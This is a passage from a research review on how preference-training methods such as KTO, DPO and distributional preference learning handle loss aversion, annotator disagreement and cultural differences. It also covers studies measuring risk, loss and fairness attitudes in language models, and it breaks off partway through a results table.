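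The last column follows from the general rule that the push is upward when the share of desirable labels exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). Raising λ_U therefore raises the share required. An annotator who judges advice as a bet applies the same rule to probabilities, approving only if the chance that the advice is right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Annotators with a λ of 2.25 already reject advice that is less than 69% likely to be right, so a developer who trains on their labels and also sets λ_U/λ_D to 2.25 counts the annotators' loss aversion twice.

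A developer can also arrive at a ratio of 1.5 without intending to model loss aversion. If 60% of the labels in a dataset are "desirable", balancing the two kinds exactly requires setting λ_U/λ_D to 1.5. Training then neither favors nor discourages an answer with 60% approval, because that is the average approval rate. Someone who saw only the weights could easily mistake this correction for loss aversion.

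KTO also doesn't settle on a compromise that matches the 60–40 split. With the reference point held fixed, this answer's contribution to the training loss is

0.6λ_D − (0.6λ_D − 0.4λ_U) × σ(β(r − z₀))

This is a straight line in σ, so its lowest point is at one end. Training therefore keeps pushing the answer in the same direction, but less strongly as the curve flattens.

Developers can also train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels without using prospect theory, though methods that do this behave differently from KTO. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares KTO with one such method, Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains the model as a classifier that predicts whether an answer will get a thumbs up. If an answer gets a thumbs up 60% of the time, the simplest form of this method has its lowest loss when the model predicts a 60% chance of approval.

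### Contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a theorem about two answers, a and b, to the same request. A share p of the comparisons, more than half, favours a, and the rest favour b. The best solution for DPO gives them the odds

π(a)/π(b) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)

If the starting model favours b strongly enough, the trained model still gives b more often, as it did in one version of the job example. A larger majority makes this less likely. At p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the starting model would have to favour b by about 58 to 1.

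For KTO, each comparison becomes a "desirable" label for the winner and an "undesirable" label for the loser. If a beats b with probability p = 0.6 and the two labels have equal weight, the net push on a is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the net push on b is −0.2. Each training step therefore makes a more likely relative to b, whichever was more likely under the starting model.

The theorem compares DPO's final result with the direction of KTO's steps, so it doesn't show where KTO ends up after a realistic amount of training. But that direction never reverses, however narrow the majority. If 51% of comparisons favour a and the starting model gives both answers equally often, DPO with β = 0.1 stops when the model gives a about 60% of the time. KTO keeps moving towards a as long as training continues, though more and more slowly.

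The proof also requires equal weights and a fixed reference point. With λ_U/λ_D = 2.25, the pushes at p = 0.6 become −0.30 on a and −0.95 on b. If a and b are the only possible answers, they can't both become less likely. At the start of training, b becomes less likely if the model gives answer a more than 24% of the time. Below 24%, a becomes less likely, even though most comparisons favour it.

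Ethayarajh and colleagues present the theorem as an advantage of KTO when feedback is noisy. They also argue that because the curve flattens at both ends, an answer far from the reference point has almost no effect on training, which protects the model from mislabelled data. They acknowledge that the model may therefore fail to learn things that are difficult but true. A sincere minority opinion can also look exactly like a labelling mistake.

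The KTO paper itself warns that the method's default settings resolve contradictions in favour of the majority, and that this conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. One way to apply this idea to chatbots is to judge each possible answer by how well it serves the person it serves worst, then choose the answer that does best on that measure.

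In the earlier choice between a safe answer and a bold one, the bold answer was slightly better for 75% of people and much worse for the other 25%, who had a λ of 3. A rule that protects the worst-off group picks the safe answer. But if people approve of the bold answer whenever it has positive value for them, 75% will approve, and KTO will make the model more likely to give it unless λ_U/λ_D exceeds 3. Even a ratio of 2.25, the well-known estimate of loss aversion, would be too low to protect the loss-averse minority.

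Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest that KTO could help minorities. Single labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons, so developers could gather more of them from people missing from existing datasets and train different models for different users.

### Does KTO import one culture's loss aversion?

KTO's default settings do not use the λ of 2.25 found in a few American graduate students, so they give little reason to worry that KTO builds those students' loss aversion into models that people use all over the world.

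KTO also applies its curve to r, the change in an answer's log-probability, rather than to sums of money like the ones those students considered. Annotators never see r, so the curve does not describe their reaction to anything. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. They leave open what the right curve would be and how it might vary between people.

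KTO does keep the reference point and the S-shaped curve from prospect theory, and both affect performance. Removing the reference point lowered Zephyr's maths score by 4.0 points and its reasoning score by 3.6. Replacing the curve with a straight line did much more damage, lowering maths from 53.5 to 42.0 and reasoning from 52.6 to 6.1. There is a purely mathematical reason for this difference. With a straight line, training can always improve its objective by making undesirable answers even less likely, while the logistic curve limits how much can be gained that way. The results therefore don't show that the curve works because it resembles human judgment.

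Bias could still enter through fixed parameters, labelling differences or majority rule.

A developer can choose a loss-averse setting and apply it to everyone. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did something similar with DISCA, a method that adjusts a finished model's choices without training it. They wanted to match people's moral preferences in 20 countries, mainly about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. For each country, the model answers as four imaginary residents based on survey data, and DISCA starts from the average of their answers. It then searches for a better answer using the prospect theory value function, which gives more weight to moving away from one resident's view than to moving equally far towards another's.

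That step uses the 1992 medians, α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, for every country, so a method designed to represent cultural differences assumes that loss aversion is the same everywhere. This assumption hardly affected the results. Removing the whole step reduced the average error on all seven models tested, but by at most 0.0042, while DISCA's errors ranged from about 0.35 to 0.67. Most of DISCA's improvement came from the imaginary residents and from pooling earlier decisions for the same country.

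KTO is more exposed than DPO to differences in how people label answers because it can learn from judgments of single answers. These judgments depend on how strict each person is, but they also carry information that comparisons lack. If both answers to one request are excellent and both answers to another are terrible, comparisons may look the same in each case, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels will differ.

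Groups A and B in the earlier example differed only in how strictly they labelled, so group A gave the two middling answers a thumbs up and group B gave them a thumbs down. KTO with equal weights makes both answers more likely if group A supplies 60% of the labels, and less likely if group B does. With DPO, the mix of groups would make no difference. Balancing the label counts corrects for how strict annotators are overall, but a single pair of weights can't correct for two groups with different standards.

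Some evidence suggests that people apply different standards to the same text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or neither, and highlighted the words behind their decision. Where annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, pairs who chose different labels highlighted about as many of the same words as pairs who chose the same label. The overlap averaged 0.59 and 0.57 respectively, on a scale where 1 means identical words. The annotators seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. The dataset has no information on their backgrounds, so these differences could be cultural or individual.

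Even if everyone labels by the same standard, the larger group decides whether KTO with equal weights makes an answer more or less likely, so the result can depend on whose labels the developer includes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Some of those verdicts may have been noise, but filtering for consistency can also remove more people from some groups than from others.

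Keeping everyone's ratings may work better than reducing them to one verdict. In an experiment reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), training on all the ratings reduced a model's toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's choice. Five-point ratings also worked better than yes-or-no labels. This is evidence about handling disagreement in general, not about KTO's formula. KTO can use every annotator's label, but its default weights still push the model toward the majority's view of each answer.

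Labelling differences and majority rule are more plausible sources of cultural bias than KTO's parameters because both operate even at the default settings. Both also occur with other methods, since DPO follows vote counts too and any method that learns from single labels has to deal with labellers' different standards.

### Humanline

KTO leaves out the part of prospect theory that deals with probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds it back to explain why online training usually works better than offline training. In online training, a model learns from answers it has just written, while in offline training it learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models.

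Liu and colleagues explain this by proposing that people judge a model by what they think it is likely to say. Prospect theory suggests that people give extreme outcomes too much weight and typical ones too little. A model's own recent answers are closer to what people think it is likely to say than old answers from other models are. Clipping, a standard technique, keeps training stable by limiting how much a large change in a word's probability can affect it. Liu and colleagues also prove that clipping is a limiting case of sampling answers according to the distortion that prospect theory describes.

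From this theory they derived two changes that developers can make to KTO, DPO and similar methods:

- They regularly replace the reference model with a recent version of the model in training.
- They clip the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each word or word fragment. A range of about 0.22 to 4.48 worked best for following instructions.

On a test of following instructions, models trained online won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline. With both changes, offline training matched online training, and for GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, it was also more than six times faster. In a second experiment, on maths problems, the modified method and online training both reached 59.3% accuracy, but the modified method collected new answers 64 times less often.

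These are useful engineering results but weak evidence that the models learned to match human perception. Most of the improvement in following instructions came from updating the reference model, not from clipping, the part that represents distorted probabilities. The method also helped with maths, where the reward depended on correctness and formatting rather than anyone's taste. More stable training could explain both results.

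Liu and colleagues assumed that people distort the probabilities of a model's answers in the same pattern as they do for money, because measuring the distortion over so many possible answers would be impractical. In the 1992 theory, a parameter called γ sets the strength of the distortion, with γ = 1 meaning none. Liu and colleagues leave open whether developers should adjust γ for each person.

No published study appears to have fitted KTO's λ or β, or Humanline's γ, to the people who rate a model's answers. In later work on risk in preference training, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) let developers choose how much weight to give to bad outcomes instead of maximizing the average. They point out that an answer everyone finds acceptable can have the same average rating as one that half the population loves and the other half hates.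 Their framework extends to KTO, but developers choose the attitude to risk rather than estimating it from people's preferences.

Estimating λ would be harder for text than for money. In the gambling experiments, researchers could compare a $100 loss with a $100 gain because both were in dollars, but text has no common unit for harm and benefit. To say that bad advice weighs twice as heavily as good advice, researchers would first need a way to establish that the bad advice was as harmful as the good advice was helpful.

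## Risk, loss and fairness attitudes measured in trained language models

When researchers give language models the same gambles they give people, most models look risk averse, but the degree depends heavily on the model and on the wording of the question. Models show little loss aversion unless the prompt suggests it, and evidence on their fairness attitudes is limited. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's attitude to risk. The comparisons so far do not isolate the effect of annotators' attitudes.

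### Models playing people from four cities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used earlier surveys in which 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing chose between gambles. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, each person's age, sex, education, income and city, and asked the models to answer as that person. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers kept the majority choice.

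To compare the answers, they assumed that an amount x has the value x^(1−r)/(1−r). An r of 0 means risk neutrality, and a higher r means more risk aversion.

| City | Participants | r, participants | r, GPT-4o | r, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

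One gamble in Sydney had an even chance of paying 20 or 0.50, averaging 10.25. The fitted values of r imply a certainty equivalent of about 7.30 for the participants, 5.60 for o1-mini and 1.70 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is an extrapolation, because the lowest sure amount offered as an alternative to that gamble was 4. Still, the models were more cautious than the people in seven of the eight comparisons, even though they were prompted to focus on differences in expected value.

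The models did not reliably reproduce the differences between cities. Sydney and Hong Kong allow the fairest comparison because the Hong Kong survey used Sydney's gambles with every sum multiplied by 100, which does not affect r under this formula. The gambles in Dhaka and Nanjing were different, and the Dhaka participants were all taxi drivers. Participants in Hong Kong were more risk averse than those in Sydney. GPT-4o reproduced the direction of this difference, but o1-mini reversed it.

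Song and colleagues repeated the Hong Kong and Nanjing tests with prompts in Chinese. All four estimates moved further from the participants' real r, although most of the original answers had been in Chinese. GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, while the other three changed by 0.12 or less. Song and colleagues suspect that the models learned mainly from English text. Their experiment can't test that explanation, and because it used one translation, it can't separate the effect of Chinese from that of the wording.

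### Reading risk aversion from a model's scores

A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, then uses a formula to convert the scores into probabilities. If a prompt allows only the answers A and B, the gap between their scores determines how often the model picks each one. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that economists have long used the same formula to describe people's choices. With two options, it is also the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers studying people must infer the scores from their choices, but they can read the scores directly from a model whose weights are public.

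In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models:

- Google's Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite
- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B
- Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 14B
- Mistral's Ministral 3 8B
- OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6

Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their average yearly return, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the return varies. The model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the formula

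V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means risk aversion. For the five models with hidden scores, they estimated β mostly from repeated answers.

All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The formula ranks the safer portfolio higher when β is above about 0.0049. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.007, would therefore tend to pick the safer portfolio, while its GPT-4o mini, at 0.004, would tend to pick the riskier one, so the two models could give an investor opposite advice.

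Risk aversion is common in models but not universal. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) tested 50 models, many of them small and now old, on five tasks. One task was the self-rating question from the Global Preference Survey, on which average answers ranged from 0 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat to 8.1 out of 10 for Zephyr-7B-Beta.

Developers can also choose a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its scores matched a chosen β. On portfolios not used in training, the model's β was 0.00009 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.0046 for a target of 0.0045. They tested their models only on portfolios, so the new attitude may not carry over to other decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports that training brought models closer to the risk preferences of assigned personas.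 The improvement was larger for losses than for gains, and the models did as well as before on a test of general knowledge.

### Do models have a stable attitude to measure?

A model has no savings to lose, and its answers can change with trivial details of a prompt. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that these numbers measure an attitude at all. Buchanan and Foster tested this by asking the seven models with public weights about the same portfolios in three ways: the original wording, a compact table and a neutral rephrasing. The estimates of β were:

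| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

Every estimate is positive, but Llama 3.1 8B is strongly risk averse with one wording and almost risk neutral with another. The most cautious of the seven models is Ministral 3 8B with the first wording, Gemma 2 9B with the second and Llama 3.1 8B with the third. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 8B vary much less across wordings.

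The order of the options matters too. Buchanan and Foster showed these models each pair of portfolios twice, swapping their positions. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the models always picked it. When the higher return came with a higher risk, the order decided the choice in 14% of pairs, with the models picking the same position both times. That share rose to 42% when the formula valued both portfolios equally. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two.

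When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before answering, the bias towards one position grew. Estimated risk aversion fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B and rose in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Many people now use models that reason at length, so estimates from single-letter answers may not describe the advice they get.

The evidence of stability is better when the wording stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by 10 and by 100 and compared the models' rankings. In a task about dividing money between shares and bonds, the original ranking explained 73% of the variation in the ranking at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times. In two other tasks it explained 45% to 64%. Models that described themselves as risk loving also tended to take more risk in the other tasks, although the link was not always significant.

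These results suggest that many models are generally cautious, but that the degree of caution depends on both the model and the prompt. People are inconsistent too, and estimates of their attitudes also depend on the questions. Sensitivity to the prompt becomes a problem when researchers compare languages or assigned nationalities. A gap between a model's answers in English and Chinese is convincing only if it is larger than the gap between two ways of asking the question in English.

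### Copying published loss aversion

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models copy the loss aversion that scientists report in people. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct decided whether to accept each of a series of coin tosses, with a possible win of $6 and a possible loss that rose from $2 to about $10. Before the choices, some prompts included the abstract of one of three meta-analyses, with an instruction to answer using only that information.

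| Abstract in the prompt | λ reported for people | λ, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| None | – | 1.09 |

The third abstract, from Walasek's team, reports a λ of 1.31 and produced a result between those from the other two. Qwen's answers followed the same order but had a much narrower range, from 1.05 to 1.17. GPT-4o's λ was 1.52 when it received Brown's full paper instead of the abstract, and 1.08 when it received Yechiam and Zeif's.

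Without a paper, GPT-4o was close to loss neutral and Qwen was slightly loss tolerant. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated λ by dividing the $6 win by the largest loss the model accepted and by the smallest loss it refused, then averaging the two ratios. A model that accepts a $5 loss and refuses a $6 one gets (6/5 + 6/6)/2 = 1.1. Someone with linear value and a λ of exactly 1 would be indifferent between accepting and refusing the $6 loss, so they could easily get 1.1 too.

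In another experiment, the prompt described made-up results instead of real papers. Qwen's λ was 1.74 when most people in the described results had refused a coin toss to win $6 or lose $5, and about 0.93 when most had accepted even a toss with equal wins and losses. Whether the imaginary study had 43 or 10,583 participants made almost no difference.

Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since models learn from text that includes scientific papers. Their experiments show that a model follows a paper placed in its prompt, but partly because it was instructed to use only that paper. GPT-4o has presumably learned from many texts that put λ at 2 or more, yet its choices without a paper in the prompt put λ at 1.09, which is some evidence against a strong effect from training.

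The risk of copying is more immediate for a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. Someone who asks it whether to take a bet might get more cautious advice if the search happens to find Brown's meta-analysis instead of a later one.

### Ultimatum games

Models' behaviour in well-known fairness experiments is hard to interpret because a model may have learned the published results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used prompts to induce an emotion in models and then offered them unfair splits in the ultimatum game. Most models rejected more offers after prompts for sadness or disgust than after neutral ones, as people do in some experiments. The paper suggests that models may respond this way simply because researchers have written a great deal about the game and how emotions affect it.

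The same problem affects tests that assign a culture to a model. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) takes its benchmarks for such tests from the small-scale societies that Henrich's team studied. A model playing a Machiguenga farmer could make a low offer because it has learned something about Machiguenga life, or because it has learned the average offer, which many papers report. Unpublished results from a new population would be a better test.

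Researchers can vary the language of a game without assigning the model a nationality. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), pairs of models played an ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. With one version of the prompt, language significantly affected the second player's earnings. After correction for multiple tests, these earnings differed between Gujarati and both English and Hindi, but not between English and Hindi. Language had no significant effect on the first player's earnings. A different idea of a fair share would not easily explain these results, because when two players divide a fixed sum, more for one means less for the other. Language may instead have changed how often the players reached a deal, or the result may be partly noise.

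### Whose answers do models resemble?

Researchers have used surveys of values to compare models with people in many more countries. "Which Humans?" (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared OpenAI's GPT with respondents to the World Values Survey. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). The team concluded that GPT most resembled people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies.

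Later studies have found the same tendency, but its strength varies between models. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared five models and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the values of WEIRD populations most closely, while BLOOM and Qwen matched them less closely. BLOOM's developers trained it on many languages, which may explain part of the difference.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' answers on a map of the world's values. When the prompt asked for the answers of a "typical person", the models' answers fell among those of the Catholic countries of Europe. They also varied much less than real people's answers. A model can therefore match a country's average and still misrepresent its people, because most of the variation in attitudes to risk is within countries.

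These surveys cover subjects such as religion, politics and family life, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model responds to gambles. A model whose answers about religion match those of Germans may not match them on risk.

### Does preference training change these attitudes?

A finished model's attitudes could come from its original training text, from supervised fine-tuning on sample answers or from preference optimization. Tests of finished models cannot separate these sources. Testing the same model before and after each stage is the best way to separate them.

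Ouyang and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison for risk. They first noticed that models with better safety ratings tended to be more risk averse, though safety explained only 8–9% of the variation in two of their tasks. They then fine-tuned five models on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. Mistral changed the most:

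| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount invested from $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Amount invested from $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Riskiness of the chosen gamble (1–6) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in shares instead of bonds (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The investment of $10 or $100 had a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times as much. With linear value and undistorted probabilities, investing is worthwhile only if 0.33 × 2.5 exceeds 0.67λ, that is, if the loss-aversion coefficient λ is below about 1.23. A drop in investment could therefore reflect more risk aversion, more loss aversion or both.

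Training on so few examples may have made the fully trained Mistral model less responsive in general, which could explain some of its apparent change in attitude. When the prompt told it to be risk loving, it still invested nothing, which Ouyang and colleagues take as a sign of lasting risk aversion. But it also hardly responded to instructions in the task with shares and bonds, where it averaged 3.92 when told to seek risk and 3.61 when told to avoid it. Its score on a test of recognizing sentiment fell from 70% to 17%. The version of Mistral trained only on harmless answers became cautious too, but a user could easily override that default. It invested $9.00 out of $10 when told to be risk loving and $0.10 when told to be risk averse.

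It is hard to know how much of the shift comes from the ethical content without a control, such as a copy of Mistral trained on the same number of neutral examples (answers about cooking, for instance). Ouyang and colleagues give one reason to think the content's meaning matters more than its vocabulary. Models also became more cautious after training on the helpful and honest examples, which never mention the word "risk". They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because the estimate compares only five models, including GPT-4o, which barely changed. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, started from a different Mistral model and also found a strong shift, with 98% of the trained model's answers to a direct question being risk averse.

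Even if the effect is real, it comes from supervised fine-tuning. No one compared or rated answers in the experiment, so it provides no direct evidence about annotators' preferences or the formulas that combine them.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after preference optimization, though on opinions instead of gambles. They tested versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.1 on 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Training increased the similarity of the models' answers to American opinion relative to their similarity to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. It made little difference relative to opinion in Australia, Brazil and Germany.

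This does not show that American annotators passed on their views. Three of the four preference-trained models learned from judgments by GPT-4. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from people, but Meta had not released the version made after supervised fine-tuning and before preference optimization, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two stages. In a related test, in which models guessed a secret word from a conversation, most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. For example, supervised fine-tuning improved one version of Mistral by 29 percentage points on American English and 15 on Indian English.

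Ryan and colleagues also found that a biased reward model does not always produce a biased language model. The reward model used to train the chatbot Starling rated almost every other country below the United States on a set of questions about countries, but the chatbot did not pick up this bias.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely set them. Preference optimization on widely used datasets then had little or no effect. The paper attributes this to the preferred and rejected answers expressing similar values. When the researchers built datasets in which the two answers differed sharply in values, preference optimization could override the values set by fine-tuning, and the result depended on the algorithm.

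If the same holds for risk, annotators' attitudes will matter most when they choose between a cautious answer and a bold one, and very little when both answers recommend seeing a lawyer. Researchers who gave annotators both gambles and pairs of answers, as suggested earlier, could test this by training two identical copies of a model, one on the choices of a high-λ group and one on those of a low-λ group. They could then give both copies the same gambles and requests for advice, each in several wordings, to see whether the copies differ on either. Any difference beyond normal variation between training runs would come from the annotators.

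## Models that learn several groups' preferences

Pluralistic alignment is the design of models that represent differing human preferences instead of one average. Researchers have tried predicting a range of scores for each answer, training on one country's ratings at a time, inferring a person's type from a few choices, and letting the strength of preferences vary. The preferences these methods can recover depend more on whether developers know who made each judgment than on the formula. Most reported improvements are modest, and no published test seems to cover people's attitudes to risk in the advice they get.

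### A range of scores for each answer

After analyzing hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL). DPL uses the same anonymous comparisons as an ordinary reward model but gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. The range should cover the values that different annotators, or annotators following different instructions, would put on the answer.

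In one version, the range is a bell curve with an average μ and a standard deviation s. When answer a beats answer b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. If a leads by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model expects a to win 92% of the time. If both are 2, it expects only 64%. A second version gives a probability to each of a fixed set of scores, so the range can have two peaks.

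Developers can then calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of s²)

A low r² suggests that something missing from the data influences the judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but 0.53 when they mixed the halves without labeling which half each comparison came from.

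They also tried requests written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer at the 1% point, near the bottom of its range, cut this to 20% in the bell-curve version of DPL and 13% in the other, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by only about two points. The benefit came entirely from this cautious scoring, since with average scores both versions ranked the harmful answer first more often than the ordinary model did.

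The information missing from this test was the instruction, so the test is only indirect evidence about disagreement between people. The earlier job example shows a more serious limitation. In that example, 75% of annotators slightly preferred the cautious answer, A, and 25% strongly preferred the bold one, B. A won 55.3% of the votes, although B had the higher average value. To fit those votes, the bell-curve version of DPL has to give A the higher average, because Φ exceeds one half only when A's average is higher. A lead of 0.13 with a combined spread of 1 would fit the votes equally well as a lead of 1.3 with a spread of 10.

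Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, without information about annotators, no method that minimizes an average loss can reliably estimate how much people differ in the value they put on one answer over another. DPL's ranges therefore depend partly on assumptions about their shape. DPL also treats the scores of different answers as independent, so it can flag two risky answers as divisive without showing that the same people dislike both.

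### What anonymous choices leave open

An even split between two answers can mean that everyone is choosing almost at random, that two camps firmly disagree, or that most people have no preference and pick one because the form requires it. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that one anonymous forced choice per person cannot distinguish these cases, however many people take part.

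The table shows four populations that would all give A 55.3% of the votes.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Would tick "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A slightly and chooses with some randomness | 49% | 49% | 0% |
| The job example | 49% | 30% | 0% |
| 55.3% always pick A, and the rest always pick B | 49% | 0% | 0% |
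| Everyone usually has no preference, and otherwise prefers A | 49% | 49% | 89% |

A developer with anonymous votes sees only the 55.3% and the first column, which are the same in every row. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the first three populations, and a "no preference" button distinguishes the first from the last. Saravanan and colleagues give an exact formula for what asking twice adds. The rate at which two people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves by half the variance of m across people, where m is a person's chance of picking A minus their chance of picking B. In the job example, m is 0.46 for the majority and −0.96 for the minority. The variance is 0.38, so the two rates differ by 19 percentage points.

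Detecting a gap that large would not take much data. With 100 annotators who each answered twice, the estimate of the 30% figure would usually fall between 21% and 39%, well below 49%. The method assumes that people decide afresh the second time. Those who remember their first choice and repeat it will look more decided than they are.

Asking each annotator twice may still not show which answer is better on average. Suppose that half of annotators prefer A by 1.83 and half prefer B by 1.13. As in the job example, A gets 55.3% of the votes and people contradict themselves 30% of the time. But here A leads by 0.35 on average, while in the job example it trails by 0.25. Asking a third time would separate these two populations, since the chance that someone picks A all three times is 33% here and 29% in the job example. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*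 (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repetitions, there are two populations that produce the same data but have opposite rankings.

The results are more optimistic if we assume that answers share features, so that a person's choice between one pair helps predict their choices between others. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions of this kind, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people exist and how common they are. They also describe a proof that choosing the best of three answers can be enough, and note that the time people take to decide gives information about how strong their preferences are. Annotators in Community Alignment already pick the best of four answers, and a website can easily record how long they take.

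### Training on one country's ratings

When developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can fit a separate reward model to each group. In the job example, this recovers each group's values, with A ahead by 1 in the majority and behind by 4 in the minority. They can then keep both models, or average the scores weighted by group size, which correctly puts B ahead.

Country labels are much less precise than that. Suppose the mild majority makes up 88% of annotators in country X and 62% in country Y, and the two countries supply equal numbers of annotators. Country then explains 9% of the variation in type, the same share as it explains for risk taking in the Global Preference Survey. The fitted lead for A is 0.60 in X and −0.16 in Y. With a neutral starting model and β = 0.1, the model for X gives A 99.7% of the time, and the model for Y gives B 83% of the time. Each model usually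 gives the answer with the higher average value for people in its country. But the 12% of people in X who strongly prefer B almost never see it, and the 62% in Y who mildly prefer A usually get B.

Another difficulty is that most countries supply few ratings. Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), which Oh and colleagues published in June 2026, starts from an existing general reward model and adapts it to one country:

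1. The general model scores both answers in each pair that people from the country have compared. Its scores imply a probability that the participant's choice would win.
2. Developers discard the pair if that probability is above a cut-off, such as 0.5, because the general model already captures the preference.
3. They weight each remaining pair by min(1, e^((r(y_w) − r(y_l))/T)), where r is the general model's score, y_w is the answer the participant chose and T is a setting near 1.
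4. They train the country's model on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, multiplied by the weights.

At T = 1, a choice gets a weight of 0.67 if the general model assigns it a 40% probability, and 0.11 if the model assigns it 10%. Oh and colleagues reason that mild disagreements reflect real cultural differences, while severe ones are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views.

Researchers trained models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada on PRISM data. The table shows how often each method picked the answer that participants had scored higher.

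| Method | OpenAssistant model, average | OpenAssistant model, Mexico | Tülu 3 model, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, unchanged | 58.6% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
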